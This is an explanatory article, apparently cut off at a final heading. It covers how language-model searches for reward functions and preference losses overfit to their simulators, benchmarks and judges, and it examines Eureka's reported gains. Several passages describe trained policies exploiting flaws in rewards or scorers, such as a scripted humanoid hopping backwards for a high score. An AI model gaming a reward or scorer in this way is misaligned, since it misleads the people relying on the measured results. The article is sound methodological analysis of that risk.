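# Overfitting to evaluation when language models design rewards and training losses

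## How do language models search for rewards and training losses?

In automated objective design, a large language model writes code for the reward function or training loss that a second model learns from. The second model trains on it, and the trained model's score determines whether the code is kept and revised. Researchers have applied the method to simulated robots since 2023 and to chat models since 2024. It is still unclear how much of the winning code's advantage reflects what its designers wanted, and how much reflects the particular simulator, benchmark or judge used for scoring.

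In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. The reward function computes these numbers, and the agent's policy is the rule that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. A policy may need millions of actions to learn anything, so much of this training takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and the objects around it would move after each action. Most other training uses a loss, which measures how bad a model's outputs are, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it.

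Good rewards are hard to write. Suppose a designer wants a robot arm to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The obvious reward is one point per successful hold, but an untrained arm may flail for a long time before it earns a point, and until then it has nothing to learn from. So designers add partial credit for moving the gripper towards the cube, lifting it, and keeping it still. Each extra term speeds up learning but also creates a way to collect points without doing the task. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an early and influential system for writing rewards with a language model, cites a survey of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% called their rewards sub-optimal.

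### The loop

A *candidate objective* is a reward function or loss, written by a language model, that is up for selection. Methods for finding a good one differ in many details but share a basic structure. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, makes this structure explicit by re-implementing 14 published reward-design methods as settings of a single program.

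The language model first receives a description of the task and some information about the environment, often its source code. If the benchmark has its own reward, called the *reference reward*, the researchers withhold it. The model then writes several candidates, usually as Python functions. A program checks that each one runs, but not whether it is any good. A few methods also check whether a candidate ranks recorded successes above recorded failures. The search then trains a policy with each candidate that passes, and a *scorer* gives each policy a score. The search keeps the candidate with the best score, or a handful of good ones, and the language model uses the results to write the next batch.

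In one round of an actual run, the language model wrote eight rewards for training a simulated robot arm to press a button. All eight ran, and each trained one policy for one million simulator steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst never did. The search kept the reward that trained the best policy, showed the language model how that reward's components (reaching, pressing and centring) had changed during training, and received a revised version. Because each reward trained only one policy, the spread from 89% to 0% reflects both the quality of the code and chance differences between training runs.

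The process has two nested loops. The *inner loop* is a single training run of a policy or model on one candidate objective. The *outer loop* is the search, in which the language model proposes candidates, reads their scores and proposes again. The inner loop uses nearly all of the compute. A search with five rounds of ten candidates, each trained for a million steps, takes 50 million simulator steps.

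The *selection score* is the number used to choose which candidates survive. It also goes into the prompt for the next round, where it influences what the language model writes. Later candidates therefore depend on what has already scored well and are not independent attempts at the task.

In most reward-design methods, the score comes from a *fitness function*, a task metric that a program computes from the policy's behaviour. For the cube, eight successful holds in ten attempts give a fitness of 0.8. Other methods show images of the behaviour to a *judge model*, a language or vision-language model that grades the behaviour. People usually write the fitness function, and Cardenoso (2025) argues that this limits how automatic the process is, since somebody must supply a metric before the search can start. Cardenoso proposes generating the metric automatically as well, which would save labour,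 but the metric would still need checking.

### The reward design problem

Researchers were searching for rewards before they had language models. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between the reward used to train an agent and the fitness a designer uses to judge it. They defined the best reward as the one that produces the fittest agent, and found it by trying every reward on a grid. Later researchers evolved rewards as small symbolic programs or tuned the weights in a fixed template. Language models extended the search to free-form code, with proposals based on the task description and earlier results.

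Ma and colleagues adapted the earlier definition to code. A *reward design problem* has four parts:

- a world model $M$, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, and the rule by which actions change states;
- a space $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions;
- a learning algorithm $A_M$, which takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy trained on $R$ in $M$;
- a fitness function $F$, which takes a policy and returns a number.

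The aim is to find

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(A_M(R))\right].$$

The goal is to find the reward whose training runs score highest on average. Training is partly random, so the same reward can produce different scores, and training once per candidate gives only one sample of them.

The formula includes both the learner $A$ and the scorer $F$, so "a good reward" means one that is good for a particular learner according to a particular scorer. The early experiments show how much this matters.

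The best reward depends partly on the learner. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird that hunts for worms at the ends of three corridors. After each meal a new worm appears at one of the other two ends, and the bird can't see it without going there. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. A bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, while one moving at random ate about 60. The best reward the search found gave the bird a little for eating and much more for doing things it hadn't done recently, and with that reward it ate 408.7 worms. This reward compensated for a flaw in the learner, which planned as though its current observation contained everything relevant and so got stuck expecting food where it had found food before. A learner that remembered which corridors it had just checked would have needed that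 reward much less.

The scorer matters as much. In the 2009 experiments, an agent gained fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, but none for drinking, and it could not eat while thirsty. Of 3,240 rewards, all those that did better than rewards based only on fitness included a penalty for thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Other rewards kept the agent from being thirsty for far longer, but it ate less. If Singh and colleagues had scored the same agent in the same world by counting steps without thirst, one of those other rewards would have won.

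The original definition averages fitness over a distribution of environments, so a reward has to work across, for example, many placements of food and water. The newer definition in *Eureka* is narrower in that it fixes one world model $M$ and doesn't require the reward to work in a slightly different world.

### Training losses from preference pairs

Searches for losses have the same structure. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposed losses for training chat models, and the search produced a loss named DiscoPOP. The candidate $f$ replaces the reward, a fine-tuning run replaces the learning algorithm, and the fine-tuned model's benchmark score replaces fitness. The general form of these losses shows what such a search varies.

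The training data are *preference pairs*, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one of which a rater preferred. Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability that the model gave it before this training began. The notation omits the prompt.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, start from the standard goal of training on human feedback, which is to earn a high reward $r$ without drifting far from the starting model:

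$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ and divides by a constant $Z$, so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

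$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

$Z$ is awkward to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) = \beta\rho, \qquad \rho = \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

The quantity $\rho$ measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. It is zero before training. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, $\rho$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

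The last step treats the preference data as a classification problem. A reward model should give the chosen answer the higher reward, and one can train it by minimising the average of some function $f$ of the difference in rewards. Substituting $\beta\rho$ for that difference removes the reward model and leaves a loss on the chat model itself, the average of $f(\beta\rho)$ over the preference pairs. Different choices of $f$ give direct preference optimization (DPO), sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) and identity preference optimization (IPO).

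| Method | Type of function | $f(\beta\rho)$ | at $\beta\rho=0$ | at $\beta\rho=1$ | at $\beta\rho=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | logistic | $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| SLiC | hinge | $\max(0,\,1-\beta\rho)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | squared | $(\beta\rho-1)^2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 |

All three losses push the model towards the chosen answer at first. Once the margin exceeds 1, the hinge loss has no gradient and the squared loss pushes the margin back towards 1, while the logistic loss keeps pushing it wider, but less and less strongly. So $f$ also controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

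Some losses in the table do not exactly match the published methods. *3D-Properties* (2024) writes the original SLiC loss with plain log-probabilities and no reference model, plus a term that trains directly on the chosen answer. The original IPO loss pushes $\rho$ toward a target of $1/(2\eta)$, where $\eta$ is its own strength setting. This matches the table when $\beta = 2\eta$, up to a constant factor.

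Tang and colleagues restrict $f$ to convex (bowl-shaped) functions. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) widens the family to quasi-convex functions, which may flatten out or bend the other way but still have a single valley, and calls functions with several valleys nonsensical. A search over code has no such restriction. In the set-up of Lu and colleagues, a candidate receives the four log-probabilities that make up $\rho$ and may return any number, as long as the candidate passes the unit tests.

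This freedom may improve results less than expected. Tang and colleagues compared several choices of $f$ and found similar trade-offs between performance and drift, but at different values of $\beta$. Lu and colleagues kept the training settings fixed while they swapped losses. Fixed settings can make one loss look better than another only because it suits those settings, just as a reward can look better because it suits a particular learner.

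### Overfitting to the scorer

*Overfitting to the scorer* is a gain in selection score that shrinks or disappears under a different valid test of the same goal. It has three sources.

*Score noise* is the part of a score that changes when somebody trains and scores the same candidate again. If twenty equally good darts players throw one dart each, one dart will land nearest the bullseye, but the captain learns almost nothing about that player's skill. Lu and colleagues report scores for two chat models trained with the same DPO loss, their own and a publicly released one. The models scored 7.888 and 7.810 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. The two set-ups may have differed in small ways, so the gap of 0.078 is only a rough hint of the size of the noise.

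*Scorer-specific gain* is the part of a score that repeats on one scorer but does not carry over to other valid tests. For example, a learner driver who practises only on the streets around the test centre passes there every time but does worse in the next town. The test is fair, but retaking it would not reveal the problem. Similarly, a reward that happens to suit one simulator's value for the friction between gripper and cube would keep scoring well in that simulator but do worse under other valid friction values.

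A *misspecified scorer* is one that would rank the wrong behaviour higher even with unlimited data and no noise. If a call centre ranks its staff by calls closed per hour, the people who hang up on customers will come out on top, however much data it collects. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the reference reward for walking in HumanoidBench, a simulated-robot benchmark, gives a high score to a scripted policy that hops along facing backwards.

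Overfitting to the scorer happens in the outer loop, where the search chooses code based on a list of scores. It differs from textbook overfitting, which happens in the inner loop when a model picks up quirks of its training examples and then does worse on fresh examples from the same source. Testing on fresh examples reveals textbook overfitting but can miss overfitting to the scorer. For example, a policy can succeed in thousands of fresh episodes of the same simulator even though the search chose its reward because of quirks of that simulator.

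It also differs from the case in which a policy exploits a flaw in the candidate reward. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and some candidates gave so much reward for open boxes that the agent kept opening them and didn't take the time to eat. The fitness function counted food, so those candidates got low scores and were rejected. An outer loop is fairly good at eliminating such candidates, but it has no comparable way to catch a flaw in the scorer, because it compares candidates using the scorer's numbers.

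## Why does the best-scoring candidate look better than it is?

How far a scorer's numbers mislead a search depends on what goes into them. A candidate's selection score is the sum of three parts:

$$s = v + b + e.$$

Here $v$ is the candidate's true value, meaning how well the policies or models trained with it do what the designers wanted, averaged over training runs. The scorer-specific gain is $b$, and the score noise is $e$. Only differences between candidates affect selection, so adding the same half point to every candidate's score doesn't change which one wins.

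The search keeps the candidate with the highest $s$. A candidate can score high because it is good, because it suits the scorer or because it is lucky. The winner among many candidates usually benefits from all three, and on average more than a typical candidate does. Since suiting the scorer and being lucky raise the score without making the candidate better, the winner's score overstates its value on average.

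Training and scoring the winner again draws a new $e$, so the average score over many repeats approaches $v + b$. More repeats cannot separate $v$ from $b$, because both stay the same in every repeat. Separating them requires a different valid test, one where there is no reason to expect the winner to have the same $b$.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts meet the same problem when they rank projects by estimated profit and fund the top one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option will on average fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

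The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to that paper, give a disappointment of 0.54 for options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 for options three apart. (The original paper had 0.22 and 0.00, so it understated the curse.) In a reward search, it is easy to tell a reward that trains an 89% success rate from one that trains 0%, even with a single run each. Choosing among the top few is harder, as is choosing in later rounds, when many candidates are small revisions of the same code.

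Suppose a search tries 100 candidates and scores each by the success rate of one trained policy. Suppose also that the true values and the noise are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05, and that $b$ is zero. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.058$. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winner scores on average about $2.51 \times 0.058 \approx 0.146$ above the mean.

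How much of that is real? When the parts are normal and independent, each one's expected share of the winner's lead equals its share of the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[v - \bar v \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(s - \bar s),$$

where bars mark averages over all candidates. Here the fraction is $0.0009/0.0034$, or 26%, so only about 0.039 of the lead is real. If the average candidate succeeds 60% of the time, the winner will report about 75% and then average about 64% when someone trains it again. The search has still helped, since a candidate picked at random would average 60%. A search without noise would have found one worth about 67.5%.

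Now let $b$ vary across candidates as much as $v$ does, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The table gives the winner's expected lead over the average candidate and the parts that make it up.

| Search | Lead in score | From $v$ | From $b$ | From $e$ | Lead after retraining, same scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates, one run each, no $b$ | 0.146 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.108 | 0.039 |
| 100 candidates, one run each | 0.164 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.096 | 0.069 |
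| 1,000 candidates, one run each | 0.213 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.089 |
| 100 candidates, ten runs each | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.100 |

In the second row, retraining the winner many times reduces its lead from 0.164 to 0.069. This removes the luck, but half of the remaining lead is $b$ and would disappear under another valid test. The last two rows both use 1,000 training runs. The search with ten runs per candidate finds a slightly better reward, but its reported score is barely half as high, so a team that competes on reported scores has a reason to choose the worse search. Averaging out the noise also makes the search better at finding $b$, because the averaged scores don't separate $b$ from the other repeatable part.

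Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimates are. In the first row, multiplying the winner's lead by 0.26 gives the right answer. Mudd and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reported that a Bayesian method of this kind performed well in simulations even when some of its assumptions failed, and gave more accurate estimates than alternative methods in an empirical evaluation. These corrections only partly suit a reward search. If every candidate gets the same number of runs, the correction shrinks all the leads by the same factor and leaves the winner unchanged. A team that estimates the noise from repeated runs on one scorer will also correct only for $e$. In the second row, its corrected estimate would be 0.069, which is still twice the true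 gain.

### When more search lowers the true value

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI safety researchers distinguish several forms of it, two of which matter here.

The regressional form is the optimizer's curse. The score is the true value plus something unrelated, so selecting for a high score also selects for the unrelated part, and the winner's true value tends to be closer to the average than its score. Both $e$ and a well-behaved $b$ have this effect. The problem is fairly benign because, with normal distributions, the winner's expected true value keeps rising as the search grows, though more slowly than its score.

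In the extremal form, the relation between score and value breaks down at scores far above the usual range. In the example without $b$, suppose that one candidate in 1,000 trains a policy that exploits a flaw in the scorer. This candidate scores 0.5 above average, although its true value is 0.2 below average. The chance that a search includes at least one such candidate is 1% with 10 candidates, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. Whenever one is present, it almost certainly wins. As the search grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000 candidates, the average winning score rises from 0.09 to 0.18 to 0.39 above the mean, so the largest search looks best to anyone who sees only the scores. But the winner's average true value falls from 0.022 to 0.016 to −0.108.

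In the equation, the flaw gives this candidate a $b$ of 0.7. More generally, a misspecified scorer makes $b$ large enough to rank the wrong behaviour first. Retraining the candidate repeats the error every time, and a second test helps only if it doesn't have the same flaw.

Real searches can also leave the well-behaved range. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that the number of independent runs can change which search method comes out ahead in program search with language models.

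### What 80 questions can guarantee

The examples so far assumed the size of the errors. Hoeffding's inequality needs no such assumption, only a known range of scores. Suppose somebody fixes $k$ candidates in advance, trains a model with each, and grades each model on $n$ questions drawn independently from a large pool. Let $R$ be the width of the scoring scale. For any one model, the chance that its average on the $n$ questions misses its average over the whole pool by $t$ or more is at most

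$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{R^2}\right),$$

because no single question can move the average by more than $R/n$. The chance that at least one of $k$ models misses by that much is at most $k$ times larger. Setting this equal to a tolerated risk $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

MT-Bench has 80 questions and a scale from 1 to 10, so $R = 9$. For 100 candidates and 95% confidence,

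$$t = 9\sqrt{\frac{\ln 4000}{160}} \approx 2.05.$$

The guarantee places all 100 averages within about two points of their true values, which is too loose to separate chat models that differ by a tenth of a point. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 for all 100 would take about 33,600 questions. Even for a single candidate, 80 questions guarantee only that the error is within 1.4 points.

The winner of such a search has not necessarily overfitted. The inequality allows for the worst case, in which every answer gets either a 1 or a 10. If individual scores have a standard deviation of two points, the typical error of an 80-question average is only about 0.22 points. All the models also answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers their averages together, and part of the error cancels in comparisons between them. The inequality is similarly loose in image classification. With 50,000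 test images, Hoeffding's inequality can guarantee with 95% confidence that measured accuracies are all within one percentage point of the true values for only about 550 classifiers. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, calculated the probabilities directly for classifiers with an accuracy of 75.6% and could extend the guarantee to 257,397.

The bound does not show that a search is safe, either, because it covers only the chance error from which questions are in the benchmark. This error is part of $b$, since a retrained model is tested on the same 80 questions. Differences between training runs add further error, as does any bias in the judge model toward a certain style. The calculation also requires that candidates be chosen without looking at earlier candidates' scores, but an outer loop uses those scores to choose new candidates.

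### What feedback adds

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied how much data an analyst needs to answer $m$ questions accurately. If the analyst fixes the questions beforehand, the amount needed grows with the logarithm of $m$. If each question may depend on earlier answers, and the answers are plain averages from the same data, the amount needed can grow in proportion to $m$. Adding noise to the reported averages reduces this amount.

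A small example in their appendix shows how the damage builds up. An analyst has $n$ data points with $d$ attributes each. All the attributes are pure noise with a true average of zero, and the analyst is looking for a weighted combination of them that has a high average. The analyst checks whether each attribute's average in the sample is positive or negative, then builds a combination that gives every attribute the matching sign. The true average of this combination is zero, like that of any other. In the sample, its expected average is

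$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With 100 attributes and 100 data points, that comes to 0.80. If the analyst had instead tested 100 unrelated combinations chosen in advance and kept the best, the winner would have averaged about 0.25. The number of questions is almost the same, but feedback roughly triples the overestimate because the last question combines small chance effects from all the others.

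An outer loop can do something similar. When a candidate with a certain term scores well, the language model keeps the term and combines it with others that seemed to help. A revised candidate keeps most of its parent's code, so it tends to keep the parent's $v$ and $b$, but its own training run draws a new $e$. Noise can therefore mislead the search for a round without inflating the next round's scores. Suitability to 80 fixed questions, or to one simulator's physics, does carry over and can build up from round to round.

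*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) simulates this process on the leaderboard of a prediction contest, using data with scrambled outcomes so that there is nothing to predict. A contestant submits one small model for each feature, ranks the features by their leaderboard scores and combines the best ones. As the contestant adds features, the error on the leaderboard falls while the error on the final test rises.

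### Why reused test sets have held up

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, and the results have been better than this theory suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled photographs. They drew new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling process as closely as they could, and retested a decade's worth of models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

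The pattern of that drop does not fit overfitting. If years of tuning to the old images had caused it, the models that scored best on the old tests should have lost the most, since they had had the most opportunity to adapt, but they tended to lose less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues suspect that the new images were simply harder. When they built another ImageNet test from the images that most labellers had agreed on, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original. In terms of the equation, most of the drop was a shift shared by all the models, which does not change which one wins.

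They could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, but that would not change which model wins either. Their results are less reassuring about the top of the ranking, which determines the candidate a search selects. The model that ranked first on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the model that had ranked fourth, 0.4 points behind it, came first.

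Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, allows a cleaner comparison because it randomly divides each contest's test data in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part, and Kaggle uses the private part to decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), examined 120 contests and found little overfitting. In the four largest contests scored by accuracy, public and private accuracy differed by no more than about one percentage point, even among the top tenth of submissions.

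Individual contestants can still overfit to the public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which the team at the top of the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and fell to eighth place on the private data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the contests with the largest gaps between public and private scores. The plots show that large gaps occur, but not how common they are, because the contests were chosen for their large gaps.

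So feedback from a fixed test doesn't have to ruin a search. Whether this also holds for rewards and losses depends on conditions that image classification and Kaggle mostly met.

Large test sets are one of them. ImageNet models were tested on 50,000 images. The contests that Roelofs and colleagues set aside as exceptions often had tiny test sets, or public and private parts that differed systematically. One had a public test of 90 items, about the size of MT-Bench. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. A simulator poses a similar problem. It can easily generate thousands of new episodes, which nearly removes the effect of chance in which episodes are sampled, but every episode uses the same physics.

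The similarity of the models also helped. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. When models fail on the same images, their scores vary less independently, so picking the best of 100 similar models inflates its score less than picking the best of 100 unrelated ones. Models from large automated searches over designs and training settings were also similar. Reward searches may have less of this protection, at least in early rounds. Policies trained with the eight button-pressing rewards described earlier had success rates from 0% to 89%. Later rounds produce more similar code because they revise a few rewards kept from earlier rounds, but a one-line change to a reward can still produce a very different policy.

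The largest difference is that a Kaggle contestant submits a fixed set of predictions and is scored on those same predictions in the private test, while an outer loop selects code that anyone who uses it has to train with again. A lucky training run doesn't matter if the designers only want the policy it produced, since that policy really is that good. But if they want a reward or loss that others can use, the luck won't carry over to the next run. Checking for it means retraining, and in these searches each repeat takes as much compute as trying another candidate.

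## What do Eureka's reported gains measure?

Ma and colleagues trained new policies with each winning reward before reporting its score, so Eureka's results avoid the simplest kind of inflation. But the fitness function, the simulator and the learner stayed the same from search to final test, and all three affect what the reported gains mean.

### How Eureka searches

Eureka gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the policy can observe. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards. Eureka trains one policy on each reward that runs, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and scores the policy with the fitness function $F$. It then gives GPT-4 the best of the 16 rewards, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions. After five rounds, Eureka returns the highest-scoring reward from any round. Ma and colleagues ran this search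 five times per task and reported the best result, so each task had up to $5 \times 5 \times 16 = 400$ candidates.

The search is greedy. Each round builds only on the best reward from the previous round, even if that reward scored lower than the best from the round before it. The prompt leaves out all earlier rewards.

GPT-4 receives the winning code and a *reward reflection*, a text summary of the training run. The summary lists $F$ and the value of each reward component at regular points during training, followed by general advice, such as to rescale, rewrite or drop a component that barely changes. GPT-4 can't notice an awkward gait unless it affects one of these numbers. *RDA* (2026), which presents a later system that analyses images of the behaviour, identifies this reliance on numbers as the key difference between Eureka and that system.

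In one example from the Eureka paper, the Shadow Hand, a simulated five-fingered robot hand, has to turn an object to a target orientation. $F$ counts how many targets the hand reaches in a row. GPT-4's first reward, $e^{-20d}$, where $d$ is the object's distance from the target orientation, scored 9.29. The reflection showed that this component had levelled off at about 0.3. GPT-4 kept it and added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities, and the new reward scored 10.43. Elsewhere on the same task, GPT-4 raised the constant from 20 to 30 and replaced a raw distance between fingertips and object with an exponential.

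The new penalty doesn't match GPT-4's description. It applies when the object's angular speed $\omega$ exceeds 5, and it equals $e^{-10(\omega-5)}$. It is close to 1 just above that threshold but falls to 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and 0.007 at 5.5, so it barely penalizes the policy for spinning the object very fast. Each reward trained only one policy, so the higher score could come from this term or from chance. The search compares only scores, so it can't detect when a term doesn't match GPT-4's description.

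### What the headline numbers count

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks in IsaacGym, NVIDIA's robot simulator. Nine are standard tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run, and 20 require two Shadow Hands to work together. They compared Eureka's rewards with each task's reference reward, written by the researchers who designed the task.

Eureka equalled or beat the human reward on all nine standard tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%. The abstract describes this as outperforming human experts on 83% of tasks, and NVIDIA announced that Eureka's rewards outperform human ones on more than 80%, so both count ties as wins. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues re-ran Eureka with the language model DeepSeek-V3 for *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), it tied with the human reward on two of the nine standard tasks. If the original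 results also included two ties, Eureka would have won outright on 76% of tasks.

The other headline number is an average improvement of 52%. It doesn't mean 52% more successes. It comes from the *human-normalised score*,

$$\frac{F_{\text{method}} - F_{\text{sparse}}}{\left|F_{\text{human}} - F_{\text{sparse}}\right|},$$

where $F_{\text{sparse}}$ is the score of a policy trained with $F$ itself as the reward. Normally, a reward no better than $F$ gets 0 and one as good as the human reward gets 1, so an average of 1.52 is an improvement of 52%.

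The denominator makes this score sensitive to how much the human reward helped. The first two rows below show invented tasks. The last two use success rates from Yang and colleagues, with the new reward taken from their re-run of Eureka.

| Task | Trained on $F$ | Human reward | New reward | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, $F$ alone teaches nothing | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.17 |
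| Invented, $F$ alone teaches a lot | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| Opening scissors | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Opening a bottle cap | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 | undefined |

A gain of ten percentage points counts as a 17% improvement in one row and a 100% improvement in the next. On the scissors task, the new reward beats both the human-written reward and the other alternative, but its score would normally mean that it is much worse than the human-written one.

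Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few tasks had extreme scores. One Eureka reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Without the upper limit, a task with that score would add about 38 percentage points to the average improvement over 29 tasks, instead of about 7. The upper limit therefore makes the 52% average improvement more conservative. The lower limit helps Eureka slightly, because a reward that does worse than $F$ alone is counted as equal to it.

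The paper also tested Eureka when GPT-4 saw only the values of $F$, without the component values. The average normalised score on the nine standard tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger drops on the more complex robots. Ma and colleagues averaged this comparison over all five restarts, so the 28.6% describes a typical search. Their other results, including the 52%, use the best of the five restarts.

The Eureka paper also plots the best reward found so far after each round, and reports that performance improves steadily. A running best would tend to rise even if the revisions were no better than fresh attempts. A more informative test kept the total number of candidate rewards the same, and two rounds of 16 did better than one round of 32 on both sets of tasks. Feedback therefore helped on average, though not reliably. In the re-run by Yang and colleagues, performance got worse during the search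 on 23% of the standard tasks. On the humanoid, the normalised scores over four rounds were 2.27, 0.41, 0.03 and 0.13, while the language model changed only the numbers in the reward.

### What retraining removes and what it leaves

For the final results, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies with the winning reward and five with the human one. Retraining removes most of the inflation that comes from picking the best of up to 400 scores. Some could remain if they retrained the winners of all five restarts and then picked the best, but luck affects an average of five runs much less than it affects a single run.

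Retraining doesn't remove the scorer-specific part of the gain, because the reward was chosen and the gain measured with the same $F$, simulator and PPO settings. The paper's confidence intervals don't rule it out either. For the two-handed tasks, they are based on 100 training runs per method, five on each of 20 tasks, and show that chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain Eureka's lead. Ma and colleagues also ran a new search in a second simulator, MuJoCo, where Eureka's humanoid reached a speed of 7.68, against 5.92 with the human reward. This is evidence that the method works in both simulators, but it doesn't test whether a reward found in one works in the other.

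The final score is also higher than a plain average would be. Ma and colleagues measured each policy at 10 checkpoints during training, kept the highest value, and averaged these maxima across five runs, so a policy that learned the task and then forgot it still kept its best score. *RF-Agent* (2026), which describes a newer reward-search system, also averages the maximum over checkpoints across five runs.

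Every reward is scored by its best checkpoint, which favours rewards whose training is erratic. Suppose two rewards both average 60% success across checkpoints, with independent, normally distributed fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 2 points for one and 10 for the other. The highest of 10 values will average about 63% for the steady reward and 75% for the erratic one. Ma and colleagues observed that training curves on the two-handed tasks were less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with human ones, so taking the maximum may have favoured Eureka there. The size of any such effect is unclear, because some of the fluctuation may reflect real changes in what the policies had learned.

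The number of attempts favours Eureka much more clearly. Its reward is the one that scored highest on $F$ among up to 400 candidates, while each human reward is a single fixed program. The human designers probably experimented too. Their reward for pushing blocks still contains many disabled lines of code, which Ma and colleagues read as traces of trial and error. But nobody recorded how many versions the designers tried or whether they used $F$ to choose among them.

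The re-run suggests that the search budget matters a lot. With about 58 training runs per task, Eureka's rewards averaged 47% success on the two-handed tasks, about the same as the human rewards' 46%. With about 80 runs, they averaged about 67%. Yang and colleagues ran Eureka as a baseline for their own method and used a different language model, so these figures don't directly correct the original ones.

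The human rewards were also easy to beat on some tasks. Yang and colleagues list seven of the 20 two-handed tasks where policies trained with the human reward succeeded at most 3% of the time. The human designers may also have cared about more than $F$. The humanoid's reward interface has settings to penalize energy use and joints at their limits, but its fitness function measures only forward progress. A human reward that gives up some speed to protect the joints therefore scores lower on $F$.

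The PPO settings, by contrast, favoured the human rewards. The benchmarks' developers had tuned them to make those rewards work well, and Ma and colleagues didn't adjust them for Eureka, whose rewards might have done better with different settings. The net effect of these factors is hard to estimate. The results support the claim that Eureka is very good at finding rewards that score well on $F$, often better than the rewards that came with the tasks. Whether those rewards train better behaviour depends on how well $F$ captures the task.

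### Where the fitness function and the task differ

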